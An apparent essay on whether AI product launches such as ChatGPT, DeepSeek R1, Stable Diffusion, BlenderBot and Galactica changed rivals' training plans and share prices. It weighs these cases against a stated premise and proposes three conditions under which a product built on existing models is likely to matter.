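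The response to R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, also concerned products. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, and describes its release of a small reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January as a response. The price cuts may well have been a response to R1, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January, so R1 can't have changed that date by much. Lower prices also leave a company with less money for training, unless they attract enough new customers to make up the difference.

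### Selling shares

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure covers only the final training run of V3, R1's base model, and excludes earlier experiments. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models at lower cost, at least in some respects. OpenAI's subscribers could already use o1, so R1's free app, like ChatGPT, showed a wide public what existing models could do.

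Share prices hardly reacted at first to the release of DeepSeek R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that they moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, 2026). That day Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

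The week's delay suggests that investors reacted to R1's fame rather than its technical merits, which specialists could judge from the first day. But investors were also reading about R1's cost that week, and the implications for chip sales could have alarmed them even if nobody had downloaded the app.

Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6% when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Kimi K3 came without a cost claim comparable to R1's, and the heaviest losses were among laboratories selling similar models, not chipmakers. This fits the idea that R1's cost claim caused most of the losses in January 2025. But the paper doesn't adjust these returns for movements in the wider market, and it warns against treating them as causal effects.

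Investors bought AI-related shares after ChatGPT. After R1 they sold shares in chipmakers, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips. Yet hyperscalers raised their capital spending by more than 70% in 2025. Some of that money was already committed, and spending might have risen even faster without R1. Even so, the fall in Nvidia's shares was a poor predictor of how much companies would build.

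### Training more powerful models

The best evidence that a release changed how rivals trained their models comes from GPT-3, which few people could use at first. OpenAI published its paper on the model in May 2020 and opened the API in June as a private test for approved customers and uses (OpenAI, 2020). By September, when it licensed the model to Microsoft, it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). It didn't remove the waiting list until November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

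In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the Gopher team had started scaling up before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

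One reason to expect a large effect is that GPT-3 came early. Cottier made three estimates of when the field would otherwise have expected such a model. The average trend in training compute pointed to 25 months later, a version that allowed for unusually large models to two months later, and a researcher's offhand remark to twelve. He gave them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

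The three estimates differ so much that their average is only a rough guide. The average still supports his view that OpenAI moved first mainly because it was willing to spend more on computing.

So far this fits premise 2, because the release with the best-documented effect on training was a frontier advance with narrow access. But Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers they needed. They seem not to have realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Publicity about GPT-3 ranks first in Cottier's list of factors that sped up the development of similar models, and attention surged after people posted demonstrations made with the API, not when the paper came out. He could not tell whether the acceleration came from inside knowledge, the paper or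 the excitement that followed. If it came from the demonstrations, even GPT-3 influenced rivals partly through a product.

The API's revenue mattered much less. OpenAI said it sold access partly to pay for its research, but Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including trial and error, cost about $49 million, well over the company's projected revenue for 2022.

Stable Diffusion more clearly helped to pay for training. Stability AI (2022) said it would use its $101 million to speed up its work on image, language, audio and video models. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Stability AI raises $101M in new funding* (2022) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was valued at $1 billion. Within two months, a popular release had turned a little-known start-up into a well-funded developer. By Cottier's estimate, the money would have paid for the computing for about two GPT-3s, though Stability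 AI's language models never reached the frontier.

In December 2025 OpenAI declared its own "code red". Qi writes that Altman did so because Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and that he moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. Qi mentions the episode only as an illustration and does not say whether any of those resources went into training. In this account a stronger model caused the alarm, which again favours premise 2.

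OpenAI, however, stood to lose ChatGPT's audience. When Google fell behind GPT-3 in 2020, it lost no customers, because hardly anyone was using a language model. By late 2025 hundreds of millions of people used chatbots and could switch to a better one. A successful product may therefore make companies react more strongly to later advances at the frontier. Comparing one launch with another would miss this effect, because it would attribute the whole reaction to the newest model.

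### Launches that provoked nothing

The table includes Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and R1 because people remember them for their effects. A fair test of premise 2 would start with every product built on an existing model, including those that had no effect and were forgotten. Two of Meta's launches come close to this.

Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3 from a few months earlier. Much like ChatGPT, it was a product built on an existing model, with further training in conversation and a public web page. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that the chatbot was occasionally antisemitic and that Meta defended it. No rival is known to have changed its plans in response.

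Galactica did worse. Meta presented it on 15 November 2022, and it stayed online for only three days, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that Meta had advertised it as a tool for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and writing scientific code, but that experts found its output biased and often false. A member of the team, quoted by Willison (2023), said that eight overstretched people had put out a base model "without checks". They had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, partly to help them tune the model later. OpenAI also wanted feedback from ChatGPT, but it tuned the model before release, which supports Habryka's argument that RLHF removed an obstacle to releasing chatbots.

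Of these three free public demonstrations of language models by large developers in the second half of 2022, only ChatGPT set off a strong response. If they were independent trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of such a response would run from about 1% to 91%, which rules out very little.

Outside developers built a much larger group of applications on OpenAI's models. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by November 2021. Suppose that 10,000 of them released a product, that none of these products affected the pace of AI, and that ChatGPT alone brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the average product, counting ChatGPT, brought powerful AI forward by about one to four minutes. On these assumptions, nearly all product work was strategically neutral, but the ChatGPT launch was not. Few of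 those developers could have produced another ChatGPT, so the average is little help to a leading laboratory considering a free chatbot for everyone.

Borri and colleagues averaged over 65 model releases rather than relying only on famous cases, and found that share prices responded more to releases by leading developers. But they sorted the releases by company, not by whether the model advanced the frontier. They also counted only major models, so a new product built on an existing model would not appear in their list.

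Rivals may also have responded to a launch without outsiders knowing. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months, during which outsiders could easily have concluded that it had no answer to GPT-3. A laboratory could likewise have enlarged its next training run because of BlenderBot or Galactica without disclosing it. That seems unlikely, since neither showed rivals much worth copying, but the dashes in the table are still weaker evidence for neutrality than they appear.

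### When a product is likely to matter

The cases suggest three conditions under which a product built on existing capability could have a large effect:

- It reveals something valuable that models can already do, or can do cheaply, and that most people with money or authority don't know about.
- A very large number of people can try it at once, and it behaves well enough to stay online.
- It threatens the income of a company that could respond by training a better model.

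ChatGPT reached a mass audience, kept it, and threatened Google's main business. Stable Diffusion also reached and kept a mass audience, but it did not threaten Google's main business, and Google held back. BlenderBot and Galactica failed to keep an audience. Text-davinci-003 was about as capable as ChatGPT but never had a mass audience.

The first condition risks being circular if we infer that a capability was unrecognised from the surprise at its release. For ChatGPT, there is some evidence from before the launch. Using information up to mid-November 2022, Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about $2.6 million in computing. He considered uses such as generating as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year, or helping a million programmers. Within weeks, OpenAI was running short of processing power for a free chatbot. Cottier, an outsider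 who had spent months on these models, had not foreseen the demand for them, and neither had OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI's early limits on access may have contributed to the overhang that ChatGPT later exposed, by holding back some developers who would have built a similar chatbot sooner. Its rules in 2020 required a review before any application went live, and treated open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as especially prone to misuse. A general chatbot is an application of that kind, so developers who wanted to release one had to persuade a reviewer first, until OpenAI relaxed its rules.

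The support for the three conditions is thin. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so seven releases can't cover them all, let alone show what each condition adds. Only Stable Diffusion helps separate the effect of a mass audience from that of a threat to a large incumbent, and Google may have had other reasons to keep its image generator private. I also chose the conditions after seeing the outcomes, which made it easy to find ones that fit. A proper test would score new products on all three conditions before release and then check which products changed rivals' plans.

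Even a product that meets every condition may lead only to copies and price cuts. A rival will respond with more frontier training only if it believes a better model will win back its users. Google's merger of its two laboratories and OpenAI's "code red" both seem to reflect that belief, but neither company has published the budgets that would show how much extra training followed.
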